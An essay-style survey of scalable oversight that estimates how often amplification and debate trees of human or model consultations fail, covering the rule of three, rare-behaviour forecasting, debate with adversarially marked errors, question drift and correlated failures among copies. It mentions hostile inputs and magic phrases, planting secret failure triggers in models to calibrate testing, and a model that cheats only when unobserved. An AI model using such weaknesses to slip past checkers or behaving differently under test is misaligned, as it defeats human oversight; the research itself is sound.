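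Neither study gives a value of ε for a tree. Clicking a phishing link is an honest mistake, even if an attacker induced it, and a hospital employee dealing with a full inbox is less careful than a forewarned researcher with one question to answer. People who talk to Claude about their personal lives are in yet another situation. But the phishing figures are useful for a tree that reads messages from outside. The rate of failures caused by attackers is the share of consultations that contain a hostile message multiplied by the share of those messages that work. If one consultation in a million contains a hostile message, a tree of a billion consultations will have about twenty such failures if 2% of the messages work, and about three hundred if 30% do.

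### What a run of clean tests can establish

For bad inputs that nobody planted, the failure rate might be so low that people have never seen a case. The obvious way to measure it is to test the person on many questions. Christiano roughly estimates that someone who writes a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to write the 10⁸ questions that he feels fairly safe relying on.

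Christiano nevertheless thinks a test of that size would be easy, because one idea can generate many questions and people only need to try the ones that look like possible attacks. Giving each of 10⁸ questions a full fifteen-minute consultation would instead take about 12,500 working years. But the shortcut relies on people recognising a possible attack on sight, and the worrying ones may look harmless.

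Suppose the test goes ahead and the person never fails. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of a clean result in *n* independent tests is (1 − ε)^*n*. Statisticians often rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n*ε ≈ 3, or

ε ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. For a tree of a billion consultations it gives:

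| Clean tests | Years for one person to write the questions | Upper limit on ε | Failures still possible in the tree, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁸ | 500 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 |
| 3 × 10⁹ | 15,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 3 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 million | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |

Even a perfect score on Christiano's hundred million questions would be compatible with up to about thirty bad inputs in the tree, though the real number could be zero. This limit assumes that the test questions are like the ones in the tree. They also have to differ from one another, because asking one question a hundred million times would show only how often the person fails on that question by chance.

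Aircraft engineers face the same problem. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to occur less than once in a billion hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), argued that testing can't establish such a low rate. If engineers know almost nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for a thousand hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another thousand. More generally, after *n* clean tests the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is about

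*n* / (*n* + *m*).

With 10⁸ clean tests behind it, a tree of 10⁹ consultations would have one chance in eleven of avoiding every bad input.

That is too pessimistic if we already have good reason to trust the person, but then most of our confidence comes from those earlier reasons and very little from the test. Suppose you think ordinary questions are equally likely to contain no bad inputs or one in a billion. In the first case the person is certain to pass all 10⁸ tests, and in the second they have a 90% chance of passing them all. A clean result should therefore raise your confidence in the first case only from 50% to 52.5%. In the second case, the tree has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad input.

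Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence such as a careful design process and a good record with similar systems. They thought this could help, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Their argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a person, whose design nobody can inspect.

### Searching for failures instead of sampling

Testers can learn more from each test by searching for inputs that are likely to cause failures. If Christiano's guess about weak searches is right, each targeted test is worth between ten and a thousand random ones. A clean result on 10⁸ targeted questions would then lower the limit on ε from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to somewhere between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The tree could contain at most three bad inputs on average if the multiplier is ten, and at most 0.03 if it is a thousand. Whether the result is worrying or excellent therefore depends almost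 entirely on the guessed multiplier.

The multiplier also differs between kinds of bad input. A team that concentrates on threats and political arguments may find those a thousand times as often as random testing would, but never try the contract clauses that become dangerous only in combination. If it found no failures, that would put a tight limit on how often threats cause them, but not on how often contracts do. It therefore makes sense to include some random questions in the tests, since they cover everything, though thinly.

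Engineers could measure the multiplier by training several versions of the model to fail on certain secret phrases, then comparing how often testers find the phrases with how often the phrases appear in random questions. These phrases might be easier to find than natural weaknesses, so the measurement would be rough, but it would be better than a guess that spans a factor of a hundred.

When a search finds failures, importance sampling is a standard way to correct for the search. If the search makes a question 1,000 times as likely as it would be in the tree, a failure on that question counts as a thousandth of a failure. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), tried this on small language models to estimate how often random inputs would lead to a particular output that was too rare to find by plain sampling. Importance sampling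 gave better estimates than both plain sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. However, it requires knowing how likely the search and the tree each are to produce a question, which is hard when people write the questions.

Christiano would be surprised if a search of this kind found an attack on a careful person. If it did, he suspects the person could be strengthened against it. That would be progress, but the earlier tests would then have been done on a slightly different person from the one in the tree, and a fix for one weakness might create another. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests should therefore start again.

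### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures loses information, because two questions can both get a good answer even though one was much more likely to get a harmful one. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each question in a sample, they estimate θ(x), here the probability that the model will do something harmful in response. They then use the highest values in the sample to work out how the maximum should grow as the number of questions increases.

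They find that the highest values usually follow a regular pattern. If θ is the highest value among *n* questions, −log(−log θ) rises in roughly a straight line with log *n*. To see what this means, suppose the worst of 1,000 questions has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 10,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase:

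| Number of questions | Failure probability on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% |

Testers who stopped at 10,000 questions would probably never have seen a failure, but they could have predicted that a million questions would include one on which the model fails about a tenth of the time. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many questions as had been tested. A sample of a million might therefore be enough to tell us something about a tree of a billion consultations, which is far fewer than the three billion tests that the rule of three requires.

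The method is much better suited to a model than to a person. Engineers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each time from a fresh start, whereas a person would remember the question. For some outputs, they can also calculate the model's probability directly. The difficulty of testing people may not matter much, since the tree would consist mostly of models, provided that the model has the same weaknesses as the person or that only the model's weaknesses count.

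The more serious limitation is that the forecast depends on near misses. It works if dangerous questions are the extreme end of a range that includes many slightly dangerous ones. The brittle person described earlier has no such range, so a sample that misses the bad questions contains only zeros and gives no trend to extrapolate. A series of gradually more tempting arguments might form such a range, but a magic phrase does not. Nobody knows which kind of bad input is more common for careful people.

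### A measurement that would settle the rate

Honest mistakes would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could run small trees on real problems, sample 10,000 consultations at random, and have experts check the answers. If the failure rate were 1%, they would find about a hundred failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% of its true value. Repeating each failed consultation several times would show how many of the failures were lapses and how many came from questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

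The test for loss of good faith would have to be about as large as the tree itself. No person could complete three billion consultations, but a model might, although that is about 1,100 times the number of messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. Other models would have to do most of the checking and pass suspicious answers to people. If they raised one false alarm per million answers, people would have about 3,000 cases to read, which a small team could manage.

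The checkers will also miss some bad answers, so the researchers would need to insert known bad answers and count how many the checkers catch. If they catch only half, finding no other bad answers limits ε to 2 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁹. This limit still assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which Yudkowsky doubted when he imagined a model that cheats only when cheating benefits it.

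A sensible approach would be to run a million consultations, use the near misses to forecast the failures in the next hundred million, and then run those to check the forecast. If it was right, there would be some reason to trust a forecast for a billion. If a failure turned up that was almost impossible under the forecast, the model would probably have weaknesses of the magic-phrase kind, and only the full three billion tests would be enough.

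## Are questions deep in the tree like ordinary questions?

Even three billion tests without a failure are reassuring only if the questions in the tree are the same kinds the testers asked. The hospital employees described earlier fell for about 2% of phishing emails about a password and 31% of those about vacation. With an even mix of the two, their failure rate would be about 16%, so a single failure rate is meaningless without specifying the mix of emails.

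Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, builds this point into a theory of debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges. Irving models the human as a random oracle *H*, which takes a question *x* and returns an answer drawn from a probability distribution, since a person may answer the same question differently on different days. A large computation, usually a tree, queries *H* at its lowest level. The tree is too large to run in full, so the debaters examine only parts of it.

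This works only if the full tree would give a safe answer despite the person's errors. Asking again takes care of chance failures, but where the person always fails, the tree has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving considers this a lot to ask of a tree, and looks for a way to add the protection afterwards, based on a weaker assumption:

*H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions *x* drawn from a distribution µ.

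Nobody needs to know which questions those are.

### An opponent who may rewrite answers

In Irving's version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark some questions in advance, up to a fraction ε of µ. Whenever the person is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice argues that a bridge can carry a certain load, and ε is one in a million. If her case depends on one rare question about a weld, Bob marks that question and changes the answer. But suppose she has three separate arguments, each sufficient by itself, and each depends on a different question with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷ under µ. Bob can mark two of these questions, for a total probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷. Marking all three would bring the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than ε, so Alice wins with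 the third argument.

Bob's changes represent the person's real errors. If Alice can win against the worst possible set of errors of that size, she can win against the actual set. If the players have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her statement survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. The guarantee is less clear for realistic players, because Bob can mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently.

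Bob's list of marked questions could also be far too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the person, the debaters ask a fresh copy of Cliff whether to reject the person's answer. Testing Cliff on random questions from µ shows whether Cliff rejects too many answers. If Cliff rejects none of three million, for example, the rule of three puts the rejection rate below one in a million. But Cliff must work out a strategy for the entire tree before the debate starts. Building Cliff up gradually is difficult because different branches may contain the same question, which rules out simply giving each branch its own share of the rejections.

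The first of Wei Dai's two objections was that nobody can check ε by experiment without known correct answers to compare with the person's. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison, although this also requires knowing µ, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". The resulting ε gives the most protection possible while the system still does useful work, but it could be well below the person's true error rate, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

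Wei Dai's other objection was that few interesting statements may have arguments this robust. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops, and asking about one particular program. Questions that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark every one of them. Alice could then win only by proving the answer without the oracle. Irving's reply didn't address this example. The objection is a serious problem for trees, because rare questions use up very little of the total probability ε that Bob is allowed to mark. If each question Alice relies on has probability 10⁻⁹ and ε is one in a million, Bob can mark a thousand of them.

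### How far a change in the questions can move the failure rate

The scheme depends on the choice of µ. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters ask the person. He expects the two to be very different. The debaters might even concentrate on strange questions, almost all of which the person gets wrong, in which case a low error rate on natural questions would provide no safety.

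Developers can sample the induced distribution by running the system, but they may not know the natural one. This is a reason to test the person only on questions from the tree. However, those questions depend on the tree's topic, such as malaria or tariffs, and they change again when the model is retrained. A test result from one tree is therefore useful for the next only if we know how much their questions can differ.

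A simple bound shows how much the difference could matter. Let µ(*x*) be the probability of question *x* in the test and η(*x*) its probability in the tree. Suppose the tree makes no question more than 2^*k* times as likely as the test does, so that η(*x*) ≤ 2^*k* µ(*x*) for every *x*. The failure rate in the tree is then

Σ η(*x*)θ(*x*) ≤ 2^*k* Σ µ(*x*)θ(*x*) = 2^*k* ε,

where ε is the failure rate in the test. The exponent *k* is the number of bits of selection, the same quantity that Christiano calls the complexity of η. For a person who fails on one test question in a hundred million, the worst cases are:

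| Bits of selection (*k*) | Largest increase in a question's probability | Highest possible failure rate | Failures in a billion consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.001% | about 10,000 |
| 20 | about a million times | about 1% | about 10 million |
| 27 | about 134 million times | 100% | a billion |

Such a tree can look normal. In the third row, the person fails on about 1% of the questions, and the other 99% can have the same mix as the test. Someone who read a hundred questions from the tree would see about one of the questions the person fails on, and might not recognise it.

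The bound gives the worst case, and the real increase may be much smaller. If one ordinary question in a million is about a certain contract and every question in the tree is about it, that is 20 bits of selection. But if people are no worse at questions about this contract than at other questions, the failure rate doesn't change. The exact increase is the average of η(*x*)/µ(*x*) over the failures in the test, so it depends on how much more common the questions people fail on are in the tree than among ordinary questions.

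The calculation is also hard to use in practice. Most long questions have never been asked in exactly the same words, so no test will include them, and the ratio η(*x*)/µ(*x*) will be infinite. Testers have to compare kinds of questions instead, such as questions about contract clauses. The bound then holds only if the person does equally well on test questions and tree questions of the same kind, which may be false if the tree picks out the hardest examples of each kind.

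### Simpler or stranger

Splitting a question can produce pieces that are easier or harder than the original. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. In the multiplication example, 3 × 5019 is easier than 351 × 5019.

Pointers can also make questions more common, since "Is [1] larger than [2]?" comes up in problems about both bridges and budgets. Ought suggests saving the person's response to each question and reusing it when the question comes up again. A tree of a billion consultations might then contain only a million different questions, which would give the person a thousand times fewer chances to see a new bad input.

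But a question can be short and common in the tree and still be unlike any question people meet elsewhere. Hardly anyone outside a tree has to decide whether [1] has property [2] without knowing what either is. Missing context can also make an ordinary-looking question misleading.

Search makes this worse because it can favour questions that people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, warns that optimisation leaves agents with mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 99 of every 100 mistakes are obvious and one is subtle. If training removes every mistake that reviewers notice, the agents will make fewer mistakes, but all the remaining ones will be subtle. A tree that relies on people to check such work would give them mostly the cases they are bad at judging.

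Selection can also compound across levels. If each copy makes some subquestions up to four times as likely as an ordinary researcher would (2 bits of selection), then after ten levels some questions could be 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as in ordinary research (20 bits). But this happens only if questions carry traces of their origins. A question about the clauses of one contract does, while a question about the date of a tariff mostly doesn't.

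The direction of drift therefore depends on whether subquestions lose the unusual features of the original problem, whether they keep the context needed to answer them, and whether anything selects questions for their effect on the reader. These are facts about how people and models split up problems, so researchers can study them.

### Long chains of people and models

Psychologists study a simpler process called iterated learning, in which each person learns from the behaviour of the one before. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, mathematical models predict that such chains end up reflecting the learners' prior biases. In one laboratory test, 288 students, in 32 chains of nine, learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. Each student's answers became the next student's training examples. Eight chains started with a rising straight line. The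 other 24 started with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, and 20 of them ended up with a rising line.

If questions in a tree behave the same way, they should become more typical of the person as they are passed down, and so less likely to be exotic. But chains that began with random pairs often ended the same way as chains that began with a falling line, so they had lost the original information. The questions deep in a tree with this problem might be ordinary but no longer have much to do with what the user wanted to know.

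Language models drift too. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models. At each step the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

final = *I* + *s* × initial.

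If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain pulls every text toward *I*/(1 − *s*), and the pull is stronger when *s* is closer to 0. Suppose difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with *I* = 8 and *s* = 0.2. After one run of the chain, a text that starts at 20 years ends at 12, and a text that starts at 5 ends at 9. Further runs would bring both closer to 10.

Perez and colleagues found such a value for every model, task and property they tested. That alone isn't very impressive, because any slope between −1 and 1 counts, even if the pull is weak. The differences between tasks are more informative. The pull was weakest when models had to rephrase and strongest when they were free to continue the text, which suggests that a tree with narrow, well-defined tasks should drift less than an open conversation. The experiment also showed that results after a single step can be misleading.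 On one task, a Mistral model produced less toxic text than a Llama model after one step, but much more toxic text after nine.

Repeated rephrasing also causes drift. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The wording soon began to alternate between two similar versions, even when the researchers switched between four models or changed the instructions. This is a problem for Christiano's plan to avoid dangerous phrases by varying the wording at random, because if rewording keeps returning to the same two versions, a phrase in either one will keep recurring.

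Longer exchanges also tend toward characteristic end states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated itself, the final messages fell in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier Anthropic finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted through philosophy and mutual gratitude into symbols with almost no words, an end state known as "spiritual bliss".

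Drift of this kind doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, let models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages and then tested them with harmful requests. The conversations changed the models' stated beliefs about the world, but the models gave safe responses more often afterwards, and most often if they had reached spiritual bliss. A copy that drifted into spiritual bliss in a tree might be harmless, but it wouldn't be much help with the question it was given.

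All these experiments pass whole messages along a chain without splitting a problem into parts. They show that small biases can build up over many steps and that the result may be more ordinary than the starting point, but not how often a tree would produce questions that people fail on.

### Subquestions from real trees

The closest thing to a working human tree is a system for summarising novels that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A program cuts the book into passages, a model summarises each one, and the model then summarises groups of summaries until one is left. People provided examples and ratings at selected points in the tree. Wu and colleagues note that all the tasks are extremely similar, since each one is to summarise some text. After training on only the first group of about a dozen passages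 and the summary that combined them, the model could handle the rest of the tree.

Even so, the inputs drifted away from those in training, because the model wrote slightly different summaries after each round of training and other tasks used those summaries as input. The effect was worse higher in the tree, although Wu and colleagues didn't measure it systematically. The lowest level always received ordinary passages from a book, while the levels nearer the top received text that models had written. So in an amplification tree, the strangest material may appear in the answers that people near the root receive.

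Ought (2020) tested what happens when people see only one piece of an argument. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review then each assessed a single step. The experiment used 49 arguments, none more than two levels deep, and collected 2,722 judgements.

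One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across the review, and no short quotation conveyed it. With one reasonable way of combining the judgements, the judges accepted every step of the argument for 9 of the 25 false claims. In eight of those nine cases they had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the steps were too complex. With a setting chosen afterwards to minimise such errors, they accepted only one false claim, so the exact rate means little.

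These questions used ordinary words. They were hard because the context was missing and because someone trying to support a false claim had chosen the quotations. Choosing quotations this way is a mild form of search, and it was enough to mislead careful readers of film reviews.

Recursive language models, in which a model calls copies of itself to work on parts of a task, provide more recent evidence. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that the number of calls varies widely. On one task that required going through a long list, a large Qwen model made about 500 calls on average in the runs it got right, while a smaller Qwen model tended to make more calls in the runs it got wrong. This suggests that models split up the same task in very different ways, though the number of calls doesn't measure how unusual the questions were.

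In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang (2026) added a second level of calls. DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy fell from 42% with one level to 34% with two on the long-list task, and from 85% to 70% on a simple search task. In one search, the model had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text. With two levels, it returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. The question had lost its connection to the text, and the model gave the answer that would be right in most other contexts.

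This is a good example of how a familiar question can be dangerous in a tree. But Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, so the fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three answers. Some of the other failures were merely answers in the wrong format.

The most encouraging result comes from arithmetic. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. One model was given all the previous working, while the other was given only the current subproblem and passed its answer back up. On problems with three to five times as much working as any in training, the model given only the subproblem got 92% right, and on even longer ones it got 76%. The model given all the working got about 10%, roughly chance for a single digit.

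Yang and colleagues explain that the long problems consisted mostly of subproblems the model had already seen. They prove that if a model sees only the current subproblem, and answered it correctly in training, it will give the same answer wherever that subproblem appears. Accuracy fell on the longest problems because some of their subproblems were longer than any in training. The proof doesn't cover new subproblems. Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because a subproblem such as square(4) contains everything needed to answer it. The film reviews show what can happen when a subproblem leaves out necessary information.

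### A study that would measure the drift

Nobody has measured how questions change in a deep tree of human consultations. Ought (2018) planned a related trial with about five participants to find out how much harder it is to split up problems when the people working on the pieces can't see the rest. A proper study would need more levels and a comparison with ordinary questions, but it would not have to be very large.

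Researchers could take 50 hard problems from different fields and build a tree six levels deep for each. Models would fill in most of the tree, as in the book project, and people would handle a random sample of the consultations. The researchers would collect 1,000 questions from each level and another 1,000 from the person's normal work. One person spending fifteen minutes on each question could answer all 7,000 in less than a year.

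A computer program could then learn to tell tree questions from ordinary ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and correctly estimates a probability *p* that a certain question came from the tree, then

η(*x*)/µ(*x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

A question with *p* = 99.9% is about 1,000 times as likely in the tree as among ordinary questions, which is 10 bits of selection. Samples of 1,000 can't reveal much more than that. Detecting 20 bits would take millions of ordinary questions, but researchers could collect those from existing records without anyone answering them.

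The more important measurement is the failure rate at each level. Experts who could see the whole problem would check the answers. If people got 2% of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong and 4% of 1,000 questions at the sixth level, the difference between 20 and 40 errors probably wouldn't be due to chance. The researchers could also give other people the same questions with the missing context restored. If the errors disappeared, the lack of context had made the questions misleading, and longer messages might help. If the errors remained, the subject matter was probably harder.

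The change in failure rate from level to level would be the best guide to how a much deeper tree would behave. If the rate rose for two levels and then stayed flat, that would suggest that questions soon lose the traces of their origins, so going deeper would add little risk. If the rate kept doubling at each level, failures would be about a thousand times as common ten levels further down. Researchers should run some of the trees with search tools and some without, because a tree that looks safe when people choose all the questions may not be safe when a program helps choose them.

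The study would mostly measure honest mistakes, which are common enough to count. If people stop cooperating only on extremely rare questions, 7,000 consultations will almost certainly include none of them. For those failures, the researchers would have to combine the measured bits of selection with a failure rate from much larger tests, then use the bound to calculate how much worse the tree could be.

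## Do copies of one person fail together?

A majority vote among copies of the person corrects lapses but not failures caused by bad inputs, so its value depends on how often the copies fail together. The copies have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots, so many of their failures probably coincide. Aircraft and nuclear engineers worked on the same problem long before anyone proposed amplification trees.

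### Two copies and one question

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make flight-control software more reliable by running several programs, written separately to the same specification, and using the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this should help less than the engineers expected. They defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For a tree, θ(x) is the probability that a copy fails on question x.

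If copies fail independently once the question is fixed, two of them both fail with probability E[θ²], the average of θ(x)². This average has two parts:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is ε², the chance of a double failure if failures were independent. The variance is the extra risk, and it is zero only if every question is equally hard. Copies that never communicate will therefore still fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some questions are harder for all of them.

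Suppose the distractible person and the brittle person from earlier both fail on one question in 10,000 on average. For the distractible person, θ is 10⁻⁴ on every question, so a vote of three copies fails with probability about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 × 10⁻⁸. A billion questions would produce about 30 failures instead of 100,000. For the brittle person, the vote prevents none of the 100,000 failures.

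Two further cases with the same average show what can happen in between:

| How the failures are spread | One copy | Vote of 3 | Vote of 9 | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01% on every question | 100,000 | 30 | practically 0 | 0 |
| θ = 10% on one question in 1,000 | 100,000 | 28,000 | 890 | 0 |
| θ = 60% on one question in 6,000 | 100,000 | 108,000 | 122,000 | 167,000 |
| θ = 100% on one question in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

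The figures are failures per billion questions, and they count a vote as failed whenever most copies fail, even if their wrong answers differ. As the number of copies grows, the majority becomes more likely to do what the person would do most often, so the failure rate approaches the share of questions on which θ is above one half. In the third row, that limit is higher than the failure rate of a single copy, and a vote of three fails less often than a vote of nine.

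Where θ is below one half, adding voters reduces failures, but often slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but it actually takes seventeen.

### Juries with something in common

Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates, is a version of this result from political theory. If voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

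The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argued in 2013 that real voters can't be independent in this way, because they see the same evidence and share the same background. They assumed instead that voters are independent once the problem and its circumstances are fixed, and that some problems mislead most people. Under these assumptions, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but even very large groups can be wrong. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that it faces a problem most voters tend to get right.

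Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do better, assuming that a voter's chance of being right is more often a given distance above one half than the same distance below it. Eckhardt and Lee had used almost the same condition to prove that several programs are better than one. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar limit for anything voters have in common, including their training. Voting still converges on the truth if the shared factor only adds noise, but if the factor sometimes makes most voters wrong, voting fails in those cases.

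### The repeat rate

It helps to have one number for how strongly failures coincide. Let *r* be the probability that a second copy fails on a question, given that one copy already has:

*r* = E[θ²] / E[θ].

If a single copy fails at a rate ε and a fraction *r* of its failures repeat, a vote of three copies fails at a rate between *r*ε and (3*r* − 2*r*²)ε. For example, if 30% of failures repeat, the vote fails 30% to 72% as often as a single copy.

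Human reliability analysts estimate the same quantity when an operator does two related tasks. THERP, the method that splits a job into small acts, gives five levels of dependence and a formula for each. With ε = 10⁻⁴, they work out as follows:

| Dependence | Chance of a second failure after a first | With ε = 10⁻⁴ | Failures left by a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ε | 0.01% | 0.01–0.03% |
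| Low | (1 + 19ε)/20 | 5% | 5–15% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6ε)/7 | 14% | 14–39% |
| High | (1 + ε)/2 | 50% | 50–100% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even low dependence makes the second failure 500 times as likely as usual. The formulas are rules of thumb, and the analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging factors such as whether the same person does both tasks and how close together the tasks are. Copies of one person who answer the same question at the same moment would surely have more than low dependence.

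### Programs written by different people

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on coinciding failures. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same small anti-missile program without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs.

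If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. Some of the students had misunderstood the same things. For example, four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

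Knight and Leveson's counts imply a repeat rate of about 1.8%, meaning that when one program failed on an input, another program chosen at random had about a 1.8% chance of failing on it too. That is 26 times the usual failure rate. A majority vote of three programs should leave between 2% and 5.5% of a single program's failures, and the rounded rates they later published give just under 6%. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right every time.

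Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed the voting method, objected along with several former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually and tested their programs too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said they had found few identical faults in their own experiments.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They added that quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A NASA group had also found that 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own didn't fail independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the benefits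 of voting by assuming independence, not that voting is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, 27 never failed. The others had 429 shared failures, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the agents made the same mistake. When asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line.

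A vote of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173 failures per million inputs. Voting did little to correct the mistake that many agents had in common.

The students in the 1986 experiment were different people with different educations. If Knight and Leveson had run 27 copies of one student who misunderstood cosines, most of the programs would probably have contained the error.

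### One person asked twice

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested how far one person's errors cancel out. They asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, half of them immediately and half three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

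Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem (2018) found the same pattern in 1.2 million guesses from three contests at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors estimated how many objects were in a large container. Averaging one person's guesses made the estimate more accurate, especially when time had passed between them. But the average of a great many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people. In a simple model where averaging one person's guesses removes their momentary noise but not their lasting bias, this means that the bias adds about as much to the squared error as the noise does.

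Most consultations call for judgements rather than numerical guesses, so studies of experts who judge the same case twice are a closer comparison. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2012) had 72 fingerprint examiners compare some of the same pairs of prints again after about seven months. In the original study, examiners missed about 7.5% of true matches. When retested on matches they had missed, they missed them again 30% of the time. They repeated none of the four false matches in the sample, though four is too few to show much.

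A repeat rate of 30% is four times the ordinary failure rate, but it also means most of the missed matches were lapses. If copies of a careful person behaved like these examiners, a vote of three would remove between 28% and 70% of their honest mistakes. That improvement would be useful, but much smaller than if the copies failed independently.

Copies may be more alike than the same examiner tested seven months apart. In that time, the examiner sleeps, forgets the case and does other work. Copies started from a single mental state share a mood and recent thoughts, so they are more like people who guess again immediately. But a copy has the advantage of not remembering the earlier answer, so it has no wish to stick to it.

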